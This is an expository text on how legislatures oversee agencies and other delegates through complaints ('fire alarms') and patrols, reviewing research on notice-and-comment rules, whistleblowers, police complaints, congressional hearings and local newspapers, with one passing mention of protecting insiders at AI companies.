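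### Why a complaint has to come early

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, explained why a complaint that arrives after the decision may be useless. Suppose, as an invented example, that the House of Representatives wants a soot limit of 8, the Senate wants 10 and the president wants 12, and that they pass a law intended to produce 10. If the agency sets the limit at 9, the House will block any law to restore 10 because it prefers 9. If the agency chooses 11, the president will veto the correction. If it chooses 13, all three will want a change, but the president will sign only a limit between 11 and 13. Unless Congress can override a veto, it can know exactly what the agency did and still be unable to restore 10.

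Any of the three could lose from the next surprise, so all have some reason to prevent surprises. Procedures help by making the agency move slowly and in public, which gives opponents time to organise while the old policy still stands. Congress can then forbid the agency to spend money on the project. It often does so in a budget bill that covers many programmes, which makes it easier for members to agree to block every agency's departures from policy at once.

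### From proposal to lawsuit

The process that the Administrative Procedure Act sets for most federal rules is called notice and comment. The table follows the account in Asimow (1994), *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*. (McNollgast is the joint pen name of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast.)

| Stage | What the agency must do | Who can raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Nothing in public | Its own staff and other departments |
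| Proposal | Publish a notice | Anyone who reads it |
| Comment | Accept written comments and release its critical data | Anyone who can find a mistake |
| Final rule | Explain the rule, answer important comments, and start again if the rule has changed too much | People whose comments it ignored |
| Waiting period | Usually wait 30 days before the rule takes effect | Anyone with access to a member of Congress |
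| Lawsuit | Defend the rule as legal and reasonable | Anyone with *standing*, the right to bring the case |

A dispute from the 1970s shows what can happen at several of these stages. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to national limits on pollution but left unclear whether air already cleaner than those limits could be allowed to get dirtier. The EPA began making a rule against this, then rejected the idea on the Justice Department's recommendation. McCubbins and colleagues think it plausible that the EPA had wanted the rule until the administration intervened.

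The Sierra Club sued, and in 1972 a federal court held that the EPA had to prevent "significant deterioration" of clean air. An evenly divided Supreme Court left that ruling in place a year later, and the EPA issued its rules in 1974.

The other side then raised the alarm in 1976, when the construction industry, building unions, rural electricity cooperatives and President Ford supported an amendment to postpone legislation on the subject until a commission had studied it. The Senate rejected the amendment by 63 votes to 31. Congress revised the Act in 1977 but left the substance of the EPA's rules almost unchanged.

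McCubbins and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to undo a policy once it is in place. The House preferred the new rules to the old policy because they combined strict standards with protection for existing factories, so it would not have agreed to go back. But the votes also fit a simpler explanation, that by 1976 most members of both chambers wanted the new policy.

### Who gains from the rules of complaint

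In the 1977 revision, legislators also tried to choose who would be heard. The House wanted the EPA to support its rules with stronger evidence and to allow cross-examination at hearings. Established industries backed most of these changes. They had much of the relevant information and could afford long proceedings, whereas most of the plants that the new-factory standards would cover did not exist yet and had nobody to speak for them. The Senate got the strongest of these proposals removed.

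Car repairs caused a similar dispute. The 1970 law made manufacturers guarantee their pollution controls for five years or 50,000 miles, and independent garages feared that owners would have to use the manufacturers' dealers to keep the guarantee. The House proposed a much shorter guarantee, which the EPA could extend only if the Federal Trade Commission agreed. The commission had already warned that long guarantees could hurt competition, so the guarantee would almost certainly have stayed short. Congress settled on two years or 24,000 miles.

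The burden of proof can matter even more than access. A company must prove a drug is safe before selling it, but as the law stood in 1989, the government had to prove a chemical was dangerous before keeping it off the market. A chemical could therefore be sold when nobody had any evidence about its safety, while a drug could not.

Legislators who design the alarms may favour their own supporters. *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (McNollgast, 1999) provides some evidence of this. In 1940 President Roosevelt vetoed a bill that would have imposed strict procedures on the agencies of the New Deal, his programme of economic reform. By 1946 Roosevelt was dead, and Democrats in Congress expected to lose the presidency. They also expected fairer treatment from judges, since Democratic presidents had been appointing them for 13 years. They now supported procedures that would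 make New Deal policies harder to undo, and the Administrative Procedure Act passed without a recorded vote.

McNollgast replies that a procedure can serve fairness and politics at once. The Senate committee's report said the Act was meant to provide "fairness in administrative operation" and to carry out "the declared policy of Congress". Procedures with both purposes are more likely to survive in the courts and in later Congresses than purely partisan ones.

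Asimow doubts that ordinary notice and comment favours the winning coalition, because it gives the law's opponents the same access as its supporters. It tends to help whoever is best organised when the agency proposes the rule, and that may be the side that lost in Congress. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* supports this with a study of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. It found that when the programme changed how it paid doctors, the agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways.

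The equal right to comment is a good answer to the charge of partisanship, but commenting takes money and organisation, and more elaborate procedures take more of both. Few ordinary buyers of peanut butter could have followed the Food and Drug Administration's trial-like proceeding on whether it should be 87.5% or 90% peanuts, which generated 7,700 pages, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

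### Insiders as sentinels

Employees often know about misconduct without reading a notice. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied who exposed alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and kept 216 cases. Almost all the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some cases may have involved negligence or mistakes rather than fraud.

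For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the problem. They credited the Enron case, for instance, to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. In 152 cases, the company had not exposed the problem itself.

| Who exposed the alleged fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
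|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, the two parties with a legal duty to police company accounts, exposed fewer than one case in five. Many of the other parties that exposed cases came across the evidence during their normal work. An industry regulator, for example, might find it while checking something unrelated to the accounts.

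Employees often suffer serious consequences for speaking up. More than a third of the employee whistleblowers concealed their identity. Of those who were named, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Auditors also had reason to keep quiet. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light some other way.

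Rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Three whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. These rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare cases, compared with 14% in other industries.

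A smaller share of lawsuits was frivolous in healthcare than elsewhere, although large rewards might be expected to attract false alarms. The difference in employee whistleblowing remained when the researchers allowed for regulation and the number of management layers in companies. But the percentages imply at most about 20 healthcare cases, and the industry may differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

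Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made employees more likely to expose fraud, though they had little time in which to observe an effect. After a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, the share of cases they exposed rose from 6% to 24%. Lawmakers can use the same tools for insiders at AI companies by protecting people who speak up, paying them or making it part of their job.

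The study covers only frauds that somebody discovered, so it can't show how many stayed hidden or whether rewards prevented any. A later study by Lee, reported by the University of Chicago's Booth business school, examined whether rewards deter fraud. Some states let whistleblowers claim rewards for reporting fraud at any company whose shares the state's pension fund owned. Companies exposed to these laws became less likely to show accounting patterns associated with fraud, and their audit fees fell by about 5%, perhaps because auditors saw less risk.

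### What happens when complaining gets harder

Chicago made it harder for some residents to complain about the police when it moved its police oversight agency about five miles, from the South Side to the Near West Side, in December 2011. Since the end of 2010, anyone with a complaint had been required to go to the agency in person and sign a sworn statement, or the agency would close the case. The move made the journey longer for many Black residents of the South Side and shorter for people in some other areas.

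Ba (2020), in *Going the Extra Mile*, compared complaints before and after the move, using the distance from the incident to the office because the data did not include where complainants lived. An extra 3.6 miles made people 8.6% less likely to sign, a fall of about 4 percentage points from the average of 46%. Ba found no similar effect when repeating the analysis as if the office had moved in May 2011, so an existing trend is less likely to explain the result.

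| Type of complaint | Average share signed | Effect of an extra 3.6 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of power, such as excessive force or an illegal search | 52% | 6.2% less likely to sign |
| Failure to provide service | 31% | 16.3% less likely to sign |
| Failure to provide service, Black complainants | 25% | 40.3% less likely to sign |

Distance therefore deterred complaints most among people who had wanted help from the police. In Los Angeles, complaints from crime victims were already too weak to balance those from suspects, and a rule like Chicago's would increase the imbalance.

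Willingness to travel was a poor guide to which complaints would succeed. Ba estimates that Black complainants would give up about twice as much time as others to complete a complaint, yet the agency upheld 2.7% of their allegations of abuse, compared with 11.1% for Hispanic complainants and 30.4% for white ones. Black complainants' allegations may have been harder to prove, or investigators may have treated them less seriously. There is still some sign that the journey screened out weak complaints, because in Black neighbourhoods the agency upheld a larger share of complaints about incidents farther from the office.

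Police behaviour seems to have changed too. Officers in non-white neighbourhoods used force more often when the office was farther away. Residents of Hispanic neighbourhoods seemed especially reluctant to complain, although police used more serious force against them. Ba suggests that some may fear exposing relatives or friends to the immigration authorities, in which case a shorter journey would not be enough to get them to complain.

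Ba also simulated dropping the requirement for a sworn statement. Investigations of poor service would rise by about 38% and investigations of abuse by about 5%. The agency would uphold about 8% more complaints of poor service, but the rate at which it upheld complaints of abuse would fall by about 10%. Making it easier to complain would thus bring in more valid complaints of poor service, but also more complaints of abuse that investigators would reject.

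International agreements can also make it easy to file a complaint but hard to get results. The environmental agreement that accompanied the North American Free Trade Agreement let residents of Canada, Mexico and the United States submit claims that a government was failing to enforce its own environmental laws. But the agreement's staff could prepare a detailed factual record only if two of the three governments agreed, and no one had to act on the record.

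### Five conditions for silence

Fire-alarm oversight depends on somebody noticing a harm in time, connecting it to the delegate, and having both the means and a reason to complain. This may not happen if the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears late, or falls on victims who cannot speak. The delegate may also work in secret, or the first harm anyone can report may already be a disaster.

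Harm spread thinly over many people can go unreported. Shareholders of a large company can together lose billions to a fraud, but each has little reason to study the accounts, and shareholders exposed only 3% of the cases in Dyck and colleagues' sample. Bawn points out that an unorganised group must first learn to understand what an agency proposes, whereas an organised one already has the expertise. If a regulator's mistake costs each of a million households $7 a year, the total loss is $7 million a year, but no household will spend $50 worth of time on a complaint.

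When harm is spread thinly over many people, better rules can largely fix the lack of complaints. A rule can let one party act for everyone, as class actions do by paying lawyers from the combined recovery. But law firms exposed only 3% of the frauds, so they seem to be better at pursuing known problems than at finding new ones. Rewards for insiders help uncover new problems, because an employee may already have the evidence.

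Rules can also let people complain on behalf of victims who cannot. People who sue a federal agency must usually show damage to their own interests, which would leave wildlife without a complainant. Lupia and McCubbins note that the Endangered Species Act of 1973 lets citizens sue over threats to protected species. The Supreme Court limited this in 1992, when it held that people who sue under the Act must still show that they have suffered a concrete injury themselves. A biologist who studies a threatened bird might qualify, but a species that nobody visits or studies may have no one who can sue, or even notice that it is disappearing, so protecting it would take regular surveys, which are a kind of patrol.

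Harm that appears late is harder to deal with, because by the time anybody complains, the damage may be permanent and the people responsible may be gone. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after someone breathes it in, so the lack of early complaints from workers was not evidence that it was safe. Making it easier for them to complain would not have helped much, since at first they had no illness to report.

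A rule can instead require evidence before the activity begins. Drug makers have to test their products before selling them, and since 1977 companies have had to submit plans for protecting nearby water and restoring the land afterward before they can open a strip mine. Putting the burden of proof on the company makes it pay to look for possible harms, but someone still has to check the tests and plans and follow up years later.

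Secrecy removes most of the outsiders who could complain. A trade association can comment on a proposed soot rule, but not on a covert operation it has never heard of. *Police Patrols vs. Fire Alarms* (2004) used the papers of dead legislators to compare how Congress oversaw the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1950, 1955 and 1958. Oversight varied with events and was by far the most vigorous in 1958, but it was never systematic, so Congress was relying on alarms even though almost nobody outside the agency could see its work.

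The political scientist Amy Zegart attributes Congress's weak oversight of intelligence largely to electoral incentives. Few organised interest groups supply information about intelligence or reward legislators for overseeing it, and most voters take little interest in it. If she is right, giving members access to secrets is not enough, because they would still gain little from spending time on them. Protected channels for employees can help, since employees are among the few people who see the work, but outsiders can't check what they report. Secret work therefore needs patrols by people with clearance and a continuing duty to look. Both chambers of Congress set up permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after revelations of abuses by the CIA and other agencies.

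Nuclear power shows why waiting for complaints is a bad way to prevent catastrophes. Suppose a country has 100 reactors, and slack regulation raises each reactor's yearly risk of a serious accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The chance of ten years without an accident would be 90% under a diligent regulator and 37% under a slack one. A legislature that initially saw a 20% chance that its regulator was slack should lower that estimate only to about 9% after ten years without an accident. If it waited for stronger evidence of slackness, it might not get any until a meltdown.

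The United States requires a licence before anyone can build or operate a nuclear plant, but a plant can deteriorate after it opens. Smaller failures can provide a warning of serious accidents. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues about this mistake, but the warning did not reach the operators of a similar reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In 1979 they made the same mistake after a valve stuck open there, and part of the reactor core melted. Requiring operators to report and share near misses can turn some of them into alarms, but operators have reason to leave out the embarrassing ones, so regulators still have to inspect the plants.

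## Whether overseers respond to alarms

A complaint controls a delegate only if it reaches the principal, the principal acts on it, and the delegate changes its conduct as a result. Some alarms never reach the right people, as when the engineer's warning about Davis-Besse did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. Others reach the right people but achieve nothing. There is good evidence that complaints from organised groups reach Congress and fairly good evidence that members answer some of them, but much weaker evidence that agencies then behave differently.

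### Counting patrols and alarms

If the 1984 argument is right, most congressional oversight should begin with a complaint. Political scientists have found plenty of oversight, but it is hard to tell how much of it begins that way. In *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, MacDonald and McGrath (2016) write that research by Joel Aberbach, and later by Steven Balla and Christopher Deering, helped show that committees put considerable resources into monitoring agencies. They also counted hearings themselves and found that from 1947 to 2010, each chamber's committees together held an average of 292 days of oversight hearings a year. The total ranged from 11 days to 926 and grew over time. Aberbach attributed the growth to larger staffs and to more frequent divided government, when the president's party does not control all of Congress.

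Hearings are only part of committees' oversight work. Selin and Grace Moore studied the two committees with the broadest oversight duties, one in each chamber, from 1999 to 2021. The committees held 3,061 oversight hearings, published 744 reports and received 6,248 documents from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Only 42% of the reports were connected to a hearing.

These totals are hard to separate into patrols and alarms. In July 2019 the news organisation ProPublica revealed a secret Facebook group in which US Border Patrol agents joked about the deaths of migrants. The House committee investigated in response to this alarm, but its staff worked much as a patrol would, reviewing posts and emails and drawing on reports by government auditors. Over two years later the committee reported that the agency had known about the misconduct for years. It never held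 a hearing on the group, so anyone judging by hearings alone would think Congress had ignored the alarm.

Committee staff seem willing to take suggestions. One told Selin and Moore, "tell us something to look into and we'll do it", but warned against expecting a hearing. The number of documents the House committee received from the GAO fell from 271 a year at the start of the period to 87 at the end. Selin and Moore suggest that journalists and watchdog groups now supply some of the information that auditors once did. That would be a shift from patrols to alarms, although members may just have lost interest in auditors' reports.

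### Who gets an answer

Bellodi (2025), in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, traced 13 million public comments on proposed federal rules to the places they came from. When many people or interest groups in a member of Congress's district opposed a rule, the member was more likely to criticise the agency on social media, ask it for information privately and call its officials to testify.

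The 1984 argument would predict this, since a member gains little from helping people who vote elsewhere. Some of these members might have objected anyway, because districts tend to elect people who share their views. If the comments do cause members to object, two equally accurate complaints can be treated differently because of where the complainants live. A harm spread thinly across the country might not produce enough comments in any one district to get a member's attention.

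The average member of Congress had a 5% chance of sending a substantive letter on any one EPA rule, according to Brookings' *Member comments*. That averages about 27 of the 535 members per rule, although prominent rules probably attract most of the letters.

Even a member who agrees with a complaint may not have time to pursue it. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, studied an earlier round of the soot dispute. In late 1996 the EPA proposed stricter limits on soot and smog. Industry groups raised the alarm in Congress, while health and environmental groups defended the proposal. Hall and Miler interviewed 15 of the 22 main lobbyists and asked how often they had contacted each of the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee. They then counted the arguments each member made for or against the proposal in letters to the EPA and at five hearings.

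Lobbyists on both sides mostly contacted members who already agreed with them. Industry lobbyists had more than three times as many contacts with allies as with undecided members. Hall and Miler argue that the lobbyists were mainly trying to help their allies do the work of oversight, rather than to change minds. They supplied data, explained research and drafted questions for hearings. One lobbyist described "panic calls" from congressional staff who needed questions for their members just before a hearing.

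Help from friendly lobbyists seems to have led legislators to argue more. Hall and Miler estimate that an environmentally minded member of the relevant subcommittee would make about one argument for the stricter limits with no contact from friendly lobbyists, and almost four after 30 contacts. On the industry side, the estimate rises from 2.5 arguments with no contacts to about 4 after 30 and 12.5 after 80. Campaign contributions had no detectable effect, although industry groups had given at least $30,000 to more than half of the committee.

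Lobbyists might have concentrated on members they expected to be active anyway. Hall and Miler tested for this and found no sign that it explained the results, but they studied only 51 members and one unusually prominent rule. If they are right, a sentinel's resources matter after the alarm as well as before it. Industry lobbyists had about twice as many contacts with the committee as health and environmental groups did, so Congress heard more from industry's allies even though both sides could raise an alarm.

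### Hearings that follow praise

The European Union's financial agencies must consult the public before they propose technical rules. These consultations could alert the European Parliament to problems, but an agency could also use them to show that it has broad support and discourage politicians from interfering. The political scientist Rachel Potter calls this kind of strategy "procedural politicking".

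Joosen, Leidorf-Tidå and Busuioc (2026), in *Who benefits from stakeholder consultations?*, tested both ideas on 217 proposals by the EU's banking, securities and insurance agencies between 2014 and 2019. For each proposal, they counted how often the Parliament's economic committee put the agency on its agenda while the Parliament had formal powers to scrutinise the proposal. On average, the committee did so about one and a half times per proposal.

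Hearings increased with the size of the consultation, by an estimated 37% or so for 59 extra commenters (one standard deviation). A consultation with an even mix of positive and negative comments would have an estimated 63% more hearings than one in which all the comments pointed the same way. These results suggest that overseers respond to alarms, but negative comments alone made no significant difference, and the number of commenters mattered more when the comments were positive.

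Joosen and colleagues suggest that members of the Parliament like to associate themselves with popular proposals. They also think agencies with good news may ask to appear at hearings. In either case, a hearing would be poor evidence that members were responding to an alarm.

However, the study may have missed some responses to criticism. The researchers judged the tone of the comments by counting positive and negative words in the agency's own summary of them. An agency has reason to summarise its critics gently. The researchers also counted any scrutiny session that featured the agency during the relevant period, which lasted 228 days on average, so some sessions may have had little to do with the proposal.

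### Complaints that wait for a new president

A principal may want to act on a complaint but lack the power. Under President Reagan, a new general counsel at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission drastically reduced the agency's enforcement of job discrimination laws, though the laws themselves had not changed. Democrats in Congress could complain, but the officials in charge had the president's support.

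MacDonald and McGrath argue that committees return to such decisions once their own party wins the presidency. The new president's appointees are more willing to listen, and a committee can ask them to reverse a policy without passing a law. The researchers call this "retrospective oversight".

Their data fit the idea. A chamber held about 85 more days of oversight hearings a year in the first two years after its majority party gained the presidency than it did when the same party had controlled both for longer. The increase was larger when the other party had held the presidency longer. For the House, the estimate is about 450 hearing days a year after one four-year term and more than 625 after 12 years. A former committee staff director guessed that each hour of a hearing takes 100 hours of staff work, so the extra days would take a lot of staff time.

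In separate data on 62 agencies from 1999 to 2011, committees in these periods held 9% more hearings with agencies that shared the new government's ideology than with other agencies. MacDonald and McGrath conclude that the committees wanted to change policy and chose agencies they expected to cooperate. Committees that mainly wanted to embarrass opponents would probably have chosen other agencies.

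The 64 years included only seven such changes of control. The study also counted hearings rather than complaints, so it can't show whether committees were responding to old complaints or pursuing new plans. Even if they were responding to old complaints, doing so 12 years late does little to deter the officials responsible, most of whom will have left.

### When each overseer waits for another

Congress is many principals, since several committees in two chambers may oversee the same agency. Having more overseers does not necessarily make a response more likely. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, showed why each may leave the work to another, even if they all want the same thing from the agency.

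In the model, an agency carries out a project for two principals. Both can see what the project costs, but only the agency knows how much of it was avoidable. Each principal can pay for an investigation that may reveal this, and both learn the result whoever paid. A principal that investigates may also gain something for itself, such as publicity. Each principal then decides how to reward or punish the agency.

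Suppose somebody complains that the Customs Service is wasting money on inspections of imported food, which matter to both an agriculture committee and an intelligence committee. An investigation would cost 8 units and would certainly reveal the truth, which is worth 6 units to each committee. Whichever committee investigates also gains 1 unit from publicity. Neither committee investigates, because it would gain only 7 units at a cost of 8, even though one investigation would bring the two committees 13 units in total.

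The same thing happens whenever the cost is between 7 and 13. If the cost is below 7, one committee will investigate and the other will benefit without doing any work. If it is above 13, the investigation isn't worth doing. Lobbyists could therefore get one committee to investigate by doing part of the work, for example by preparing enough of the evidence to cut the committee's cost from 8 to 6.

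Better investigations can make matters worse. Suppose an investigation now costs only 2 units but sometimes fails, and the two committees' chances of success are independent. A second investigation helps only if the first fails and the second succeeds.

| | Each investigation succeeds 75% of the time | Each investigation succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a second investigation makes the difference | 25% × 75% = 18.75% | 20% × 80% = 16% |
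| Gain to the second committee, including publicity | 18.75% of 6, plus 1 = 2.13 | 16% of 6, plus 1 = 1.96 |
| Cost of investigating | 2 | 2 |
| Committees that investigate | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that the committees learn the truth | 94% | 80% |
| Joint gain after costs | 9.25 | 8.6 |

As investigations become more reliable, the second committee can more safely leave investigating to the first. The committees are then less likely to learn the truth, and their joint gain falls.

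The 1984 argument mostly avoided this problem by assuming that committees could get the information in an alarm with almost no effort. That is reasonable if a complaint comes with proof, since nobody then has to investigate. Gailmard suggests that agencies also know things that interest groups don't, in which case the committees can learn from an alarm only where to look. Party leaders could solve the problem by assigning the work to one committee. Telling both committees to care more about oversight would not necessarily help, because each would value the investigation more but still hope that the other would do it.

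Having many overseers may weaken Congress. Clinton et al. (2014) found that when more committees oversaw an agency and the president came from the opposing party, Congress had less influence than the president over the agency's policy. This fits Gailmard's model, but committees that disagree could also weaken Congress by giving an agency conflicting instructions.

*Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein 2017) recommends giving committees overlapping responsibilities. A committee may avoid holding a hearing if it fears that the rest of Congress will respond with a law the committee dislikes. If no other committee can hold the hearing, the complaint goes unanswered. Having more committees makes it more likely that at least one is willing to act, but it also gives each willing committee more reason to wait for another to investigate. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether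 unwilling committees or expensive investigations are the bigger obstacle.

### Whether agencies change

Action by members of Congress does not guarantee a change in policy. President Clinton approved the stricter soot and smog limits in June 1997 despite objections from industry's allies on the Commerce Committee. Hall and Miler did not measure whether the objections changed any details of the rule. They point out that when members disagree, an agency gets mixed signals and may be freer to do as it likes.

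Sometimes an alarm leads to a response and a correction. A former committee staff director told MacDonald and McGrath about a call from a nurse. A drug was building up to toxic levels in patients with kidney problems, some people had died, and the label didn't mention the danger. The staff director took this to the FDA, which resisted for a while and then had the label changed. The staff director added that the agency was "afraid of us" because of the committee's other investigations. However, staff are more likely to remember and repeat their successes.

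Feinstein studied a list of 14,431 alleged failings by federal agencies, drawn from inspectors general, the GAO and newspaper editorials. The list therefore mixed the results of patrols with alarms. Feinstein checked whether Congress held a hearing on each problem within a year and whether the problem reappeared on the list the following year. Problems that received a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that did not. By this estimate, hearings prevented about 47 problems a year from recurring, out of an average of 656 listed each year.

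In one case, Congress ordered the road safety agency to build a database of accident claims after faulty Firestone tyres caused more than a hundred deaths. The agency was slow to start until members of Congress criticised it at a hearing in 2002. It finished the first phase nine months later.

These results are encouraging, but a problem can disappear from the list without anyone fixing it. An editorial writer may move on to another subject, or an auditor may decide not to repeat a criticism after Congress has dealt with it. Committees may also choose problems that agencies can easily fix, although Feinstein tried to compare similar cases.

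Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, used a measure that doesn't depend on complaints. Federal agencies check samples of their past payments to see how many were improper, meaning that the agency should not have made the payment or paid the wrong amount. Improper payments came to $247 billion in the 2022 financial year. Both parties want fewer of them, so Congress would almost certainly count a drop as an improvement.

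When a committee questioned an agency about improper payments, the agency's rate usually fell in later years, but only slightly. Ban and Hill's estimates of the average effect were about a tenth the size of a cut that the White House budget office has described as a success, which was 1% a year in one programme's rate. Across the programmes that had to check their payments, the average rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021, despite decades of hearings and five laws.

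The rate also appeared to rise in the year of a hearing. Ban and Hill think agencies were looking harder and finding more mistakes, because the rate fell afterward. A legislature that judged its oversight by the first year's figures might conclude that the oversight had made things worse.

Improper payments are a demanding test of hearings, because some happen when an agency lacks the information to check a claim, and a hearing can't supply it. An agency can more easily change a label or finish a database. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but Ban and Hill's measure is more trustworthy because it doesn't improve just because critics stop complaining.

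Neither study could measure deterrence. Suppose the prospect of a hearing keeps an agency's improper payments at 6% when they would otherwise be 12%, and an actual hearing lowers them to 5.9%. A comparison of agencies with and without hearings would find the 0.1-point reduction from the hearing but miss the 6-point reduction from the threat, because all the agencies faced the same threat. Ban and Hill acknowledge that they estimated the effect of an additional hearing beyond the general threat of oversight. If that threat works perfectly, there may be no violations, and so no justified complaints or hearings to study.

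To measure deterrence, researchers need a case in which the chance of a response changed for reasons unrelated to the delegate's conduct. The Los Angeles police came close to such a case in 2002, when a backlog led the department to relax its complaints procedure. Cases are harder to find in Congress, because an election that makes committees more likely to respond may also bring in a new president, who can change the agency's policy whether or not anyone has complained.

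## News media as an alarm

Fire-alarm oversight is easier to test in the news media than in Congress, because the amount of coverage a delegate gets can depend on things unrelated to its conduct, such as where a newspaper sells or whether the Olympics are on. Researchers have used this variation to find out whether press coverage changes what delegates do.

The press differs from an interest group as an alarm partly because it reaches more people. A member of Congress who gets a lobbyist's call can quietly ignore it, but a published story can reach voters, regulators and every committee on the same day, and each of them knows that the others may have read it. Doing nothing is therefore riskier, although each committee may still wait for another to investigate.

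Reporters can also check a claim before they publish it, and their outlet's reputation suffers if they get it wrong. For readers who trust the outlet, a checked story is closer to hard evidence than to cheap talk. But news organisations need an audience, so an editor may stop covering a dull rule after a day, while a trade association will follow it for years because its members' money depends on it.

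### Politicians who get covered

Politicians who get a lot of coverage may differ from others in many ways, so comparing the two groups would not show what the coverage did. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2008) addressed this problem by using the overlap between newspaper markets and congressional districts. Newspapers sell around cities, while district borders depend on population counts, court rulings and party politics. A paper writes more about a member of the House of Representatives when a larger share of its readers live in that member's district. In the north of one Missouri district, the main paper had 93% of its readers in the district. People in the south read *The Kansas City Star*, which had only 18% of its readers in the district and so had less reason to write about their representative.

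Snyder and Strömberg call this match "congruence". For each county, they took the share of each paper's readers who live in the district and averaged it across the papers sold in the county, weighted by sales. Suppose one paper has 90% of its readers in the district and makes up 60% of the county's sales, while another has 20% of its readers there and makes up the other 40%. Congruence is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

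| Outcome | Estimated difference between no match and a perfect match |
|---|---|
| Articles about the representative | About 50 more a year in each paper (a typical paper prints 100) |
| Voters who can name a House candidate | 28 percentage points more (the average is 31%) |
| Representative's appearances as a witness at hearings | 46% more |
| Gap between the two parties' voting records | About 25% smaller |
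| Federal spending per resident | About 10% more |

The evidence about voters is the strongest. It held up when redistricting moved a county into a district that its newspapers covered either more or less than the old one. A better match between a county's newspapers and its district also didn't help people name their senators or say which party controlled the House, as it should have if these readers were just more interested in politics.

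Snyder and Strömberg acknowledge that their evidence about representatives' behaviour is weaker. In the redistricting test, the effect on spending fell to between 3% and 5% and was barely distinguishable from chance. They also measured coverage of every kind, so they can't show that alarms caused the effect. Local papers report a representative's successes too, and some members may have worked harder to win praise rather than to avoid blame. Extra spending is also not clearly a sign of less drift, because it pleases the district that reads about it but taxpayers elsewhere help pay for it.

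In India, newspapers seem to have made state governments more responsive to people in need. *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) studied 16 states from 1958 to 1992. When food production fell by 10%, a state with median newspaper circulation per person increased its public distribution of food by about 1%. A state at the 75th percentile of circulation increased it by 2.3%. States with higher circulation also spent more on relief after floods damaged crops.

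In Besley and Burgess's model, the press informs voters about what the government did. People who escaped a drought can learn from a newspaper whether politicians helped those who didn't, and can vote accordingly, so even a politician who cares only about re-election has a reason to help. A state government hardly needs a newspaper to find out that the harvest has failed, because under official codes dating from the 1880s, local administrators already had to watch for falling production and rising food prices.

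The results for newspapers in different languages support this explanation. Governments responded more where people bought more newspapers in regional languages, which poor local voters were more likely to be able to read. Circulation of English and Hindi papers made no clear difference. If the pattern arose only because people in better-educated states read more and their governments treated them better, it should have appeared for English and Hindi papers too.

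In another test, Besley and Burgess used only the differences in circulation that newspaper ownership could explain. Circulation was lower where political parties owned more of the titles, perhaps because readers trusted those papers less. The results held, but a state where parties own the newspapers may neglect its poor for reasons other than low circulation. The study also counted copies rather than stories, so it can't link particular reports to particular relief.

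### Someone has to pay reporters to look

A newspaper's investigation benefits many people who never buy the paper. Local papers have relied on advertising for about 60% of their revenue, which could easily make them poor watchdogs. The biggest factory in town may be a major advertiser and employ many of the readers. Earlier research found that local papers slanted their news in favour of local companies.

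Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, tested whether companies break more rules after a local daily closes. They identified 33 closures between 2003 and 2015, which affected 1,357 factories, shops and other facilities belonging to listed companies. They measured how federal violations at these facilities changed from the three years before each closure to the three years after, and compared this with the trend at facilities in places that had not lost a paper. Violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

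These percentages are easy to misread because Heese and colleagues used the logarithm of one plus the number of violations, and of one plus the penalties in dollars, and most facilities have no violations in most years. If a closure led to 1.6 extra violations a year for every 100 facilities, each with the typical penalty of $15,000, the two measures would rise by about 0.011 and 0.15, almost exactly as the study found. That would be an increase of about a tenth over the average of 16 violations a year for every 100 facilities. The study infers that violations became more serious after closures, but a modest increase in ordinary violations would produce the same figures.

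The study could count only the violations that agencies caught. If closures also make violations harder to catch, the true increase is larger. More inspections are unlikely to explain the increase, because federal workplace safety inspections did not change significantly after closures. Facilities also released more toxic chemicals, which can be measured without anyone proving a violation.

Economic decline might both close a town's newspaper and lead its factories to cut corners to survive. To separate the effect of closures from that of decline, the researchers used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers. Papers were more likely to close in the three years after Craigslist arrived, and violations rose after the closures that its arrival could explain. Craigslist has no obvious effect on factory safety except through newspapers. Still, 33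 closures is a small number, and some companies may have moved violations from one facility to another rather than committing more of them.

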